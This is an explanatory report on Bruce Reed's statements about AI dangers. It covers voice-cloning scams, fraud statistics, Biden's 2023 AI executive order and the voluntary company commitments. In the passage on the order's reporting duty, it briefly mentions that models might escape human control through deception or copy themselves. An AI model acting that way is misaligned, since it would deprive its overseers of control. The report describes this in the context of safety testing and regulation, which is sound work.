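# Bruce Reed's public statements on AI dangers, deepfakes and fraud

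## Who Bruce Reed is and where his statements are recorded

Bruce Reed (born 1960) is an American political adviser who served as White House deputy chief of staff for policy under President Joe Biden, from January 20, 2021 to January 20, 2025, and led the administration's work on artificial intelligence. In the autumn of 2023 he warned in the press about voice cloning, the use of AI to produce new speech in a particular person's voice from a short recording. He thought it could make people stop trusting the voices they hear on the phone. Since March 2025 he has been head of AI at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates films, television and now AI products for families.

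A cloned voice can be a deepfake, a wider term for AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that passes for a real person or event. *Deepfake 2024* (2024), a legal article on AI in election campaigns, limits the word to video and audio that show real people without their informed consent. That definition excludes an AI picture of an invented police officer and a campaign video in which the candidate's own staff have tidied up his hair. Eric Adams, as mayor of New York, sent residents automated calls in a clone of his own voice, speaking Mandarin, Spanish and Yiddish, according to Business Insider's *Biden's AI chief says 'voice cloning' is what keeps him up* (2023). Adams had obviously consented, so the narrow definition excludes his calls. The wider one probably covers them, since people stopped him in the street to ask whether he spoke Mandarin. The wider definition also fits Reed's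 usage better, since Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, quote him on fake images of Biden and of Biden's dog.

### How AI came into the job

Reed outlined his career in the House Oversight Committee's *Interview of Bruce Reed* (2025). He earned an English degree from Princeton and a master's in English literature on a Rhodes scholarship, and began writing speeches for Senator Al Gore in 1985. He then worked on domestic policy in Bill Clinton's White House for all eight years. From 2011 he spent almost three years as chief of staff to Biden, who was then vice president. He joined Biden's presidential campaign in 2019 as the policy adviser who traveled with the candidate, sitting next to him in a van for "400 or 500 miles a day".

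Common Sense Media's *White House AI Chief Bruce Reed to Head Common Sense AI* (2025) describes Reed as having overseen policymaking across the administration and the president's annual State of the Union address to Congress while he was deputy chief of staff. AI was a small part of the job at first. After leaving office, Reed said in Sidecar's podcast episode *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools* that a few colleagues had worried about AI early, mainly on national security grounds, but that OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 surprised most of the White House, including him.

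Biden's own interest then made AI a higher priority. Boak and O'Brien report that during 2023 his science advisory council discussed AI at two meetings, his Cabinet discussed it at two others, and Biden himself questioned technology executives and civil society groups.

Reed refers to two measures from that year throughout his later remarks. The first is the voluntary commitments, a set of safety promises without legal force that leading AI companies made to the White House starting in July 2023. Security Magazine counts 15 companies. Reed told Sidecar that the companies could not lawfully meet on their own to set shared practices, so the White House gave them a place to talk. The second is Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023. It gave federal agencies many AI-related tasks and imposed some reporting duties on developers. President Donald Trump revoked it on January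 20, 2025, according to BABL AI's *White House Touts Key AI Actions Following Executive Order*.

Making sure departments carry out an order like this is ordinary work for a deputy chief of staff. Its tasks had deadlines of between 90 days and a year. On January 29, 2024, just after the first deadlines passed, Reed was due to convene the White House AI Council, the senior officials who oversaw agencies' work under the order. The White House announced the same day that agencies had reported finishing every 90-day task. Nine agencies had sent the Department of Homeland Security their assessments of what AI could do to critical infrastructure such as the electric grid.

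### Why a non-technologist spoke for the White House

Business Insider called Reed Biden's "AI chief", and Politico called him the "AI Whisperer", a phrase Common Sense Media repeats. Neither was an official title. The White House also had a chief science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, and another adviser, Ben Buchanan, who took questions from Scripps News on the electricity that AI consumes. Yet Reed, who has two degrees in English, did much of the talking about AI.

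One of the hosts of the Sidecar podcast asked him roughly that question. Reed, who had already volunteered that "I'm not a tech expert", answered that organizations and countries often go wrong by trusting people who seem to know what they are doing but do not know how it affects the ordinary person. He said a leader needs to watch what is happening and explain it in words that people outside the field can follow. He also thought the newness of AI had helped inside government, because no department had yet decided which turf it wanted to defend.

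That is a reasonable defense of generalists, though Reed is one himself and has an interest in making it. His position probably explains more. The order spread work over most of the government, and Reed's office could call the departments together. Reporters also wanted to know what the president thought about AI, and Reed was often with him, including at Camp David when Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. Reed also had a record in technology policy, though not in technology itself. By November 2020 the Biden campaign was already naming him as its top person on the subject.

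Reed did not claim to have done the expert work himself. He told Sidecar that "a couple of great people" had driven the drafting of the order. He is a good witness to the president's alarm because he was there. But when he gives a technical figure, such as how many seconds of speech a cloning program needs, he is presumably repeating what a specialist or a demonstration had shown him, so the figure needs support from another source.

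Reed's earlier technology work was mostly negotiation. He advised Common Sense Media on technology policy from 2015 to 2020 and helped bring about the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which lets consumers find out what information companies share about them and with whom, and have it deleted. The best account is a Reuters story in Insurance Journal, *Top Biden Tech Advisor Is Critic of Internet Firms* (2020), because it relies on other people who were involved. The campaign began as a ballot initiative, a proposed law put directly to voters, and the technology companies opposed it together. Reed drafted language that Apple could accept, and Apple broke away from the others. The initiative now looked more likely to succeed, so the rest of the industry agreed to negotiate, and state legislators passed a bill that kept most of the initiative's force but left companies a chance to soften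 it later. Alastair Mactaggart, the real estate developer behind the initiative, said Reed "wasn't an ideologue who would take his toys and go home". Reed's views on the internet companies were harsher than that suggests. In 2020 he and James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, published a chapter attacking Section 230, the federal law that protects those companies from lawsuits over what their users post.

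### The record of his statements

Reed's known remarks on AI from his time in office fall within about a week. The fullest source is his Associated Press interview, which Boak and O'Brien published on October 30, 2023, the day of the signing. They quote him directly, but he talks almost entirely about Biden, describing what Biden saw and saying the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone".

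Two other ideas in the same story are often associated with Reed but are Biden's. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, recalled the line about moving faster than the normal pace of government as Biden's. The reporters also paraphrase "Biden's view" that government had acted too late on social media. Reed had criticized the social media platforms before he took office, but his clearest direct statement of that lesson for AI dates from 2026. The story also contains nothing from him on algorithmic discrimination, which is unjustified unequal treatment of people by an automated system, for example in hiring or credit. For his time in office, that concern has to be inferred from the order he worked on.

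On the same day, The Washington Times (2023) quoted Reed describing the order as the next step in a strategy to gain AI's benefits and reduce its risks. The Washington Times attributes the claim that these were the strongest actions any government had taken to the White House in general, while CMSWire attributes it to Reed. Both quotations may well come from one prepared statement, in which case the two accounts don't conflict, though CMSWire also gets the date of the signing wrong by a day.

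Reed's most personal remarks, in which he said voice cloning kept him awake, are available secondhand. He made them to Politico, and Business Insider reported them. Business Insider's Indian edition dates its article 1:07 a.m. on November 6, 2023, which was the afternoon of November 5 in Washington, so the conversation took place on or before November 5.

The record for 2024 contains few statements by Reed. The January announcement about the AI Council names him but does not quote him. When the administration spoke about AI fakes that year, other people's statements made the news. Biden called for a ban on AI voice impersonation in his State of the Union address on March 7, about two months after a robocall scam had imitated his own voice, according to Nextgov's *Biden calls for ban of AI voice impersonations* (2024). In May, Prabhakar spoke to the press about sexual deepfakes when the White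 House asked companies for voluntary help against them, according to Fortune (2024). Reed oversaw the State of the Union, so he very likely knew the March line before Biden delivered it, but the statement is Biden's. Recordings of panels and briefings may well contain more statements by Reed, so the few found here don't show that he was silent that year.

Since March 31, 2025, when Common Sense Media announced his appointment, Reed has spoken for that organization, mostly about children. A Mashable interview followed immediately, and Creative Collaboration's *Kids and AI* (2025) is a repost of it dated April 1. The House Oversight Committee questioned him on August 5, 2025, as part of an investigation into Biden's alleged mental and physical decline. Reed was legally required to answer truthfully, so the transcript is a strong source for his jobs and their dates.

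It is harder to tell when the Sidecar episode was made, because the podcast's website gives no date. Reed had by then appeared on *Time* magazine's 2025 list of influential people in AI, and he speaks of OpenAI's video generator Sora as a new release. This suggests that the episode was recorded in late 2025, though it may have been published some weeks later. Software produced the transcript, which gives the name of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as "Dariyama Dey". The transcript is reliable enough for the general sense of Reed's answers, but not for arguments that depend on a single word. The episode also mixes his current opinions with his memories of 2022 and 2023. His recollection that deepfakes "scared the heck out of" Biden fits what he told the Associated Press at the time, but other recollections can't be checked in this way.

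Three sources date from 2026. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) is a lightly edited transcript of an interview with Reed for the website Tech Policy Press. The same site published *We Make Sure Kids' Pajamas Are Safe. Why Not Their AI?* (Reed, 2026) on the same day, and it is the only piece from the period that Reed wrote himself. *A Conversation with Common Sense Media's Bruce Reed* (OpenAI, 2026) is a public talk with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. Hard questions are unlikely there, because Lehane has known Reed since about 1992 and the OpenAI Foundation helps fund the institute that Reed leads. The transcript of the talk sometimes puts Lehane's question and Reed's answer under one speaker label, so it is safe to quote only where the content makes clear who is speaking.

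| Date | Reed's role | Source | Subject | Form of the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Deputy chief of staff | Boak and O'Brien (Associated Press) | Biden's reaction to AI, fake images and voice cloning | Direct, from an interview |
| October 30, 2023 | Deputy chief of staff | The Washington Times | Purpose of the executive order | Direct, probably from a prepared statement |
| November 5, 2023 (U.S. time) | Deputy chief of staff | Business Insider | Voice cloning and trust in phone calls | Direct quotation, second-hand from Politico |
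| January 29, 2024 | Deputy chief of staff | The White House | Meeting of the AI Council | No words of his own |
| March 31, 2025 | Head of AI, Common Sense Media | Common Sense Media | His appointment; AI and children | Direct, prepared statement |
| April 1, 2025 (repost) | Head of AI, Common Sense Media | Creative Collaboration (from Mashable) | Preventing harm to children | Interview, in a repost |
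| August 5, 2025 | Head of AI, Common Sense Media | House Oversight Committee | Career and current job | Direct, official transcript |
| Undated, probably late 2025 or early 2026 | Head of AI, Common Sense Media | Sidecar | The White House and ChatGPT, scams, trust, jobs | Direct, machine-made transcript |
| May 21, 2026 | Head of AI, Common Sense Media | Hendrix | Social media's lessons, voluntary commitments | Direct, lightly edited transcript |
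| May 21, 2026 | Head of AI, Common Sense Media | Reed | Safety testing of AI for children | His own article |
| Posted June 27, 2026 | Head of AI safety initiatives, Common Sense Media | OpenAI | Children, schools and AI | Direct, with unreliable speaker labels |

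## The warning about cloned voices and phone scams

Reed's best-known remark on AI, made to Politico, is that "voice cloning is one thing that keeps me up at night". Business Insider carried it in early November 2023 under a summary that changed "one thing" to "the one thing", a stronger claim. Reed also called the technology "frighteningly good" and thought the public had not yet grasped what perfect voice fakes could do to daily life. He said that "no one will answer the phone if they can't be sure" the voice is real. In his Associated Press interview from about the same week, Boak and O'Brien quote him as saying that cloning can take "three seconds of your voice" and make "an entire fake conversation".

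Reed's warning contains three independent claims: that the technology works from very little audio, that criminals will use it widely, and that people will stop trusting voices on the phone. He made the claims about audio and trust outright, but the 2023 quotations are less explicit about criminals. Boak and O'Brien attribute the worry about older Americans and fake loved ones to Biden, and the scam cases in the Business Insider article are the reporter's examples. But Reed later compared the number of scams with what he had "anticipated", so he evidently expected a lot of them.

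### How cloning works, and how much audio it needs

A cloning program starts from a general model of speech. Its developers train the model on recordings of many people until it can turn written words into sound and represent what makes one speaker different from another, such as pitch, timbre and accent. This training is slow and expensive, but the developers don't have to repeat it for each new voice. The user uploads a short recording of the target, and the program converts it into a set of numbers describing that voice. The user then types a sentence, and the program uses those numbers to generate the sentence in the target's voice. In some tools the user speaks into a microphone instead, and the program changes the voice but keeps the words and timing, which suits a live call better.

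A few seconds of audio can be enough because the general model already covers how English sounds, so the sample only has to show which voice to use. A longer recording usually gives a better copy, though, because a few seconds contain very little about how a person laughs or cries.

Reed's figure of three seconds has some support. Business Insider cites a report by the security software company McAfee in which three or four seconds of audio produced a clone with an "85% match". McAfee sells protection against voice-cloning scams, and an 85% match does not mean that the clone fools 85% of listeners. ElevenLabs, whose tool Eric Adams used for his calls to New Yorkers, asked for less than a minute of audio in 2023 to make what it called a high-quality clone. In mid-2025, Rachel Tobac, who runs a firm that trains people to resist such attacks, gave CNN's Lyngaas an estimate of less than 15 seconds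 of speech for a believable clone. She said she had needed one to two minutes of clean recording six months earlier.

If Tobac is right, the three-second figure in 2023 was closer to what a program could do in a demonstration than to what an attacker could count on. The difference hardly matters now, because by her account the audio needed fell at least fourfold in half a year, and anyone who has posted a video with sound has supplied 15 seconds.

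Business Insider describes a mother in Arizona who took a call in April 2023 from a man pretending to have kidnapped her daughter. "It was completely her voice," she told a local news outlet. Her account is good evidence of how the call felt to her but weaker evidence that software produced the voice, because a terrified parent may hear a likeness in any crying girl. Adams's calls are a better test of whether cloned voices fool people, because the voice was certainly a clone. It left some residents wondering whether the mayor spoke Mandarin. They had no reason to be suspicious, but neither does a grandmother who picks up the phone. Even suspicious listeners have less to go on than they used to, since odd breaths and pauses no longer reliably give a clone away.

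Cloning a voice did not take much skill either, even before Reed spoke. Lajka (2023), in *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy*, describes a doctored video from February 2023 in which Biden appeared to attack transgender people. The fake, made from a news report about tanks, drew hundreds of thousands of views within days. ElevenLabs had opened its voice-cloning tool to the public that January and soon reported increasing misuse. Vice found clips made with the tool on the message board 4chan, in which the cloned voices of Joe Rogan, Ben Shapiro and Emma Watson made racist and violent remarks. Reed was therefore describing a technology that already existed and predicting how people would use it.

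### The family-emergency scam

The crime Biden worried about is an old one, the impostor scam, in which a caller pretends to be a relative, official or company. Kathy Stokes, director of fraud prevention at AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans, described a typical case at a White House meeting in January 2024. According to AARP, a grandmother took a call from someone who seemed to be her grandson. In an unsteady voice, he said he had been in a car accident and hit a pregnant woman, and he begged her not to tell his parents. He then put his "lawyer" on the line, and the grandmother lost $45,000.

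The accident gives her a reason to hurry. The plea for secrecy keeps her from calling the parents, who could quickly end the fraud. The handover to the lawyer means the false grandson has to be convincing for only a few sentences, since after that she expects to hear a stranger's voice.

Cloning improves only the opening of this script. The criminal takes a few seconds of the grandson's speech from a video on social media, identifies his grandmother from the same accounts, and generates a short, distressed message. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned in March 2023 that scammers were using cloning to "enhance" family-emergency schemes. AARP's account does not establish that anyone cloned the grandson's voice in the $45,000 case. An unsteady voice and a frightened listener may have been enough, as they were for years before the software existed. Stokes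 was talking about what comes next, and said that once criminals can combine personal details with the grandchild's actual voice, "it's like the industrial revolution for criminals".

### Cases with well-known voices

The clearest cases of misuse since Reed's warning involve politicians, whose voices are easy to find and whose staff can quickly confirm that a call is fake. In January 2024, just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received an automated call in a clone of Biden's voice. According to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, the voice told Democrats that voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again, and that their votes would count in November instead. As in real campaign calls, voters could press a button to opt out of future calls. Senator Richard Blumenthal played the message at a hearing later that year. He said the man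 who made it was a street magician, known until then for bending spoons and escaping from straitjackets (U.S. Senate, 2025).

The call supports what Reed said about the technology. It is less useful for judging his expectations about fraud, because its maker was trying to influence votes and nobody who answered lost money.

In May 2025 someone impersonated Susie Wiles, Trump's White House chief of staff. Fox News' *FBI investigating efforts to impersonate WH Chief of Staff Susie Wiles*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says Wiles told associates that someone had hacked the contacts on her personal phone. Some people who took the calls heard a voice like hers, and government officials believed the impostor had used AI. The same month, the FBI warned of a continuing campaign of text and voice messages from people posing as senior officials, according to WBUR's *May I ask who's calling?*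 (2025). Crooked Media's *How AI Is Weaponizing Voicemail* (2025) reports that by July the State Department had confirmed that someone posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio had contacted at least five high-ranking officials.

In the Wiles case, the stolen contact list probably mattered as much as the voice, since it gave the impostor people who would expect to hear from her. This may help explain why voice cloning has not spread through ordinary crime as fast as one might expect. The audio costs almost nothing to make, but a scammer still has to find out how to reach the target and whom the target trusts.

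### Why total fraud losses do not measure voice cloning

Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, a figure that often appears next to warnings about AI. It covers every kind of fraud reported to the FTC, including fake investments and shops that never deliver, whether or not anyone used AI. The 2025 total is higher, at $15.9 billion from 3 million reports, and it also includes fraud that didn't involve AI.

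The narrower category of impostor scams doesn't show how much people lost to cloned voices. The FTC (2026) puts losses to these scams at $3.5 billion in 2025. Nearly $1 billion of that went to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as government agencies. The remaining $1.6 billion or so covers all other impostors, including false relatives, and the agency does not separate cases that involved AI. Some of the costliest schemes begin with a fake security alert from a bank, which doesn't require the criminal to imitate a particular person's voice.

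The best available breakdown is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The report has a separate section on AI for the first time.

| Reported losses in 2025 | Amount | Counted by | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fraud | $15.9 billion | FTC | Every type, with or without AI |
| Impostor scams | $3.5 billion | FTC | False banks, agencies, companies, relatives and others |
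| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | FBI | Every type, with or without AI |
| Complaints that mention AI | $893 million | FBI | 22,364 complaints of all types |
| Investment scams that mention AI | $632 million | FBI | Part of the $893 million |
| Distress scams | Over $5 million | FBI | False relatives or friends in an emergency |

The two agencies' totals overlap, so adding them would count some losses twice. In the FBI's figures, complaints that mention AI account for about 4% of all losses, and investment scams make up about 70% of that 4%. Some of these scams use cloned celebrity voices, but many rely on AI-written chat messages. Distress scams, the crime Biden had in mind, account for about one in every four thousand dollars lost. It is unclear from the FBI's wording whether the $5 million covers all distress scams or only those with suspected AI use. If it covers all of them, the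 share due to cloning is even smaller.

That $5 million is only part of the cost of voice cloning, because criminals also use cloned voices to pose as executives and order wire transfers. Businesses reported losing over $30 million to similar schemes involving AI, but the FBI does not say how many of these used a cloned voice. The reported cost of voice cloning therefore lies somewhere between a few million dollars and a few hundred million, and the data do not support a narrower range.

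Growth in impostor fraud is a poor measure of how often scammers use AI. Complaints to the FBI about people posing as government officials nearly doubled, from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, but only 260 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI.

### Reed's correction

Reed returned to the subject on the Sidecar podcast, after a host asked how families and businesses could protect themselves. He said a lot of this scamming was clearly happening, but "it isn't happening on the scale that I anticipated". This surprised him because it seemed so easy to do. Scammers had approached elderly members of his own family, who were "too hard of hearing to fall for it". The machine-made transcript could have wrongly added or dropped a "not", but his surprise makes sense only if he had expected more scams than he saw.

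Reed made the remark about two years after the warning, when he no longer held office. Nagarajan and Mejias, in *Sidecar Sync*, list the episode under January 29, 2026, but it was probably recorded in October 2025 or soon after. Reed mentions that "we just were able to pass" a California law on warning labels for social media, and Common Sense Media's *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections* (2025) dates the governor's signature to October 13, 2025.

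Reed gave no figures for what he had expected in 2023 or for what he was seeing now. His correction is honest, but it is based on impression, and the FBI did not publish its AI figures for 2025 until the following April.

Underreporting would fully explain the gap between Reed's fears and the statistics only if people fooled by a cloned voice were far less likely to report it than other fraud victims. Many victims tell no one, and an FTC official, Greisman, says in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* that reported losses are a fraction of the real ones. But this applies to fraud of every kind. If only one victim in ten reports, the true losses from distress scams and from all other fraud are both ten times higher, and cloning is still as small a part of the problem. Shame might make victims of cloned voices less likely to report, since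 it is embarrassing to mistake a stranger for one's own grandson, but people who lose their savings to a false romance are presumably embarrassed too.

A better version of the argument is that victims report the crime but never learn that AI was involved. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling" for this reason, and the FBI itself thinks many victims of investment scams don't realize how much AI was used. This is convincing for investment scams, because nobody can tell from a chat message whether a person wrote it. But a victim of a family-emergency scam usually discovers the fraud as soon as she reaches her real grandson, and she remembers that the caller sounded just like him. Because these victims can't tell a cloned voice from a good human mimic, some will blame AI when the caller was only an actor on a bad line, and others could mistake a clone for a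 mimic.

Because of under-reporting, the true number is higher than the official one, perhaps much higher, but it probably still falls short of the original forecast. The simpler explanation for the shortfall is that criminals have cheaper methods that work. They can send a text message about a frozen bank account to a million people, whereas a clone of a grandson's voice is useful only against his own family.

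### Whether people have stopped trusting the phone

Reed remained concerned about trust after he made the correction. He had said earlier that if families needed secret words to recognize each other, it would completely change how people deal with one another. Near the end of the conversation, he said he continued "to worry most about the loss of trust".

Reed's line about nobody answering the phone has not literally come true. Impostor scams have been the most frequently reported fraud since 2020, and reported losses to them have nearly tripled over that time. Criminals could hardly earn that much if people had stopped believing strangers who contact them. But Reed said people would stop answering if they couldn't be sure who was calling, and that condition has not really been tested, because most people have never had a call from a cloned voice. Ordinary spam had also taught many people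 to ignore unknown numbers long before 2023, so even a sharp fall in answered calls would be hard to attribute to cloning.

Trust has weakened more visibly inside organizations. WBUR notes that easy voice cloning casts doubt on systems that identify customers by voice. Amith Nagarajan, the Sidecar host who asked Reed for advice, has set up verification rules for his company's senior managers and a code phrase for his family. An employee at the company had once driven to an Apple Store and almost bought gift certificates because of a request that seemed to come from the chief executive. Nagarajan doesn't say whether the request was a call or a text, so it may not have involved cloning.

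### Remedies

On January 31, 2024, a little over a week after the New Hampshire primary, the White House held a meeting on voice fraud, led by Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. The heads of the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, attended, along with academics and people from the telecommunications industry. AARP's account of the meeting does not mention Reed.

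In February the FCC made it illegal to use AI-cloned voices in robocalls to consumers. AARP presents this as a response to the New Hampshire calls rather than a result of the meeting. The ruling suits that case well because a caller who dials thousands of homes leaves traces with the phone companies and may have a business or career to lose. It does much less to stop a scammer posing as a grandson, who dials one number by hand and is already committing a crime, so another ban is unlikely to deter him.

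The FTC also finalized an Impersonation Rule in 2024, which lets it sue for refunds and civil penalties. It has since brought a dozen cases and obtained over $70 million for consumers, about 2% of what people reported losing to impostors in 2025 alone. As the agency describes it, the rule covers people who pose as governments and businesses, so it does not cover a scammer who poses as a relative.

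Boak and O'Brien write that the danger of false images and sounds led Biden to make labelling a priority. The 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to issue guidance on labels and watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify a file as AI-made. Fortune (2023) quotes Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, calling watermarking "one piece of a much broader set of actions" against AI-powered scams. Watermarking is of limited use against phone fraud, because it helps only if the company behind the tool inserts the watermark, the watermark survives the phone line, and something at the other end checks for it. A criminal can avoid it by choosing a tool that doesn't add one. A label could do more for a video on a social network, where the platform can check the file before anyone sees it. Software that tries to detect clones without a watermark works well in the laboratory but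 is unreliable outside it.

A safe word is a word or phrase that relatives agree on in advance and keep off the internet, so that anyone who calls for help can prove who they are. It is free, and it works however good the clone is because it relies on what the caller knows rather than how they sound. But the family has to agree on the word before the call comes, and a grandmother who believes her grandson is in jail has to remember to ask for it and insist on it even when the caller sobs that he can't think. Hanging up and ringing the grandson on his usual number is about as good and needs no preparation, but it also depends on a frightened person stopping to check, which the caller's plea for secrecy is meant to prevent. No trial has shown how often people manage to use either method under pressure.

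Reed expected firm legal protection and technical verification to be difficult, but thought technology would eventually fix some of the problems it had caused. In the meantime, he suggested that parents and children talk about what they come across, because he thought teenagers were better than their parents at spotting fakes. AARP puts the AI-related losses that older people reported to the FBI at $352 million, compared with about $126,000 for complainants aged 17 or younger. Older people also have far more money to lose, so these figures are weak evidence of who is easier to fool.

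## The executive order and the weighing of different harms

Phone fraud, the danger Reed said kept him up at night, takes up very little of the executive order that Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order only encourages independent regulators to consider using powers they already have against fraud, such as the FCC's over robocalls, but it required the companies building the most powerful AI models to send the government their safety-test results. This difference doesn't show that the White House cared less about fraud, because a president can instruct the Commerce Department but has much less say over the FCC or the FTC. The White House's text of the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), leaves independent regulators out of its definition of an agency.

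### The launch

Reed presented the order as tough and good for the technology. In *White House rolls out comprehensive executive order on AI*, Andrews quotes him calling Biden's measures the "strongest set of actions" any government had yet taken to make AI safe. The quotation continues with the line about benefits and risks that The Washington Times carried, so Reed made this claim himself, as well as the White House.

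Whether the boast was true depends on what "strongest" means. Boak and O'Brien note that China had already set some rules for AI, and the European Union was finishing a comprehensive law after more than two years of work. Reed's claim is most plausible if it refers to how much of the government was involved. He told Sidecar that, as far as he could tell, this was the longest executive order in American history, partly because cabinet members were so keen to include their own departments. But most of its instructions went to officials, so if strength means binding rules for companies, China was arguably ahead already, and the European law went much further when it took effect in 2024.

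Reed had called Biden both impressed and alarmed, and scientists had given Biden some reason to be impressed. A Nobel Prize-winning physicist had explained to him how AI might help account for the origins of the universe, and another scientist had shown him how it could model 100-year floods now that climate change has made past records less useful. Four days before the signing, his final review of the order with aides took 70 minutes instead of the planned 30.

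No statement by Reed about algorithmic discrimination has surfaced from 2023 or 2024, and none about national security beyond general remarks on making AI "safe and secure". The order therefore shows the administration's policy on these harms, not how much weight Reed personally gave them. Its main measures were these:

| Harm | Measure | Who had to act | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in housing | Guidance on tenant screening and on online advertising of housing and credit | Housing Department | 180 days |
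| Bias in lending | Checks of loan and home-appraisal software | Two financial regulators, "encouraged" to consider it | None |
| Bias in hiring | Guidance for companies with federal contracts | Labor Department | 365 days |
| Bias in criminal justice | Report on AI in courts, policing and prisons | Attorney General | 365 days |
| Threats to national security | Compulsory reports on the most powerful models and largest computing clusters | Commerce Department, then the companies | 90 days |
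| Consumer fraud | Use of existing powers | Independent regulators, "encouraged" to consider it | None |

### Bias and civil rights

Software can discriminate without using anyone's race. Suppose a landlord's screening program rejects every applicant with an arrest record. If the local police arrest Black residents more often than white residents for the same conduct, the program will turn away more Black applicants, including some who were never convicted. The order directed the Housing Department to explain how screening based on criminal, eviction and credit records can violate existing laws such as the Fair Housing Act. Such guidance creates no new offense, but landlords and software companies can use it to learn what could get them sued.

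The hiring measure was narrower because it covered only companies that do business with the federal government. In criminal justice, where a mistake can put someone in jail, the order required a report but did not ban any use of AI. The Attorney General had to examine AI in sentencing, bail, parole, police surveillance and crime forecasting, and identify where it could make law enforcement more efficient and accurate. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the administration's principles on AI, told Boak and O'Brien that police use of AI, including at the border, was one of the biggest challenges inside the government. Facial recognition works less well for some racial groups than for others, and police have made mistaken arrests after using it.

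Biden could set stricter rules for the government's own software. In *Open Government in Action*, a July 2024 speech, Mulligan (2024) described the White House budget office's new rules for federal AI that affects people's rights, such as facial recognition. Agencies had to look for algorithmic discrimination in these systems and reduce it.

Civil rights groups had pressed for such measures, and Reed may not have been their main contact. Vice President Kamala Harris met civil rights, labor and consumer leaders about AI on July 12, 2023. An account by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2023) names several senior officials who attended but not Reed, though it also mentions unnamed staff, so he could have been there. On the order's first anniversary, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights welcomed the agencies' work on bias in *Anniversary of AI Executive Order Renews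 Call for Action*, but said it could not let the order be "the end of the story".

### National security and the reporting duty

The order's toughest requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The requirement applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as broadly trained models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The order's examples of such tasks are helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, finding and exploiting software flaws, and escaping human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards, presumably because users may find ways around them.

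Nobody can be sure before training what a model will be able to do, so the order used computing power as a stand-in for danger. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, though in practice no cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for that long.

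A computing threshold is easy to check, and it spares small companies. But a developer who finds a more efficient way to train can build an equally dangerous model without crossing it. To account for this, the order directed the Commerce Department to update the conditions regularly.

A company above the threshold had to report its training plans, who held the finished model and how it protected both from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. Government scientists had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to report any tests they had already run on biological weapons, software attacks, attempts to influence events and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had never tested for biological risk would have had no results to send. The reporting requirement did not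 let the government stop a release, even if the results were very bad.

*What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) reports that the order put the national security adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy, Reed's position, in charge of drafting a memorandum on how the military and intelligence agencies should use AI. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, announced on October 24, 2024 that Biden had signed the memorandum (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). It also formally authorized the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024). Reed's role in this work is little known, which may be because Sullivan gave the public speech.

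Reed's own statements on these dangers date from after he left office. He told Sidecar, probably in late 2025, that AI could put cyberattacks and biological weapons on "hyperspeed" but could also speed up the defenses against them. He concluded that America had to stay ahead, because "if we're the ones leading the way, then we can set the rules".

Speeding up both attack and defense can still change the balance between them. An AI system might find a software flaw and write the repair within an hour, but a hospital with old computers could take months to install it. The delay is worse in biology, since people still have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions of patients. Reed's point about leadership is sound but incomplete, because a country that leads must also want rules. American companies were leading in January 2025, when Trump revoked the rules Biden had set.

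In the same conversation, Reed called the catastrophic risks "theoretical downsides" that people could lose sleep over if they wanted to. In the near term, he was more worried about people falling into their usual ruts. He sounded more concerned when he spoke to Hendrix in May 2026, after the release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that had alarmed officials. He said such products could pose "enormous" national security challenges and that the national government should watch for them.

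### What the companies promised

The voluntary commitments came before the order. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them on July 21, 2023, after about two months of negotiation. Eight more companies joined on September 12, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

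The companies promised to have both their own staff and outsiders test their systems before release. Most already tested internally, so the outside testing was the larger change. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves and disloyal employees, and to give outsiders a way to report security flaws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) adds that they agreed to publish reports on their systems' capabilities, limitations and inappropriate uses. They made further promises on watermarking and research into AI's risks to society.

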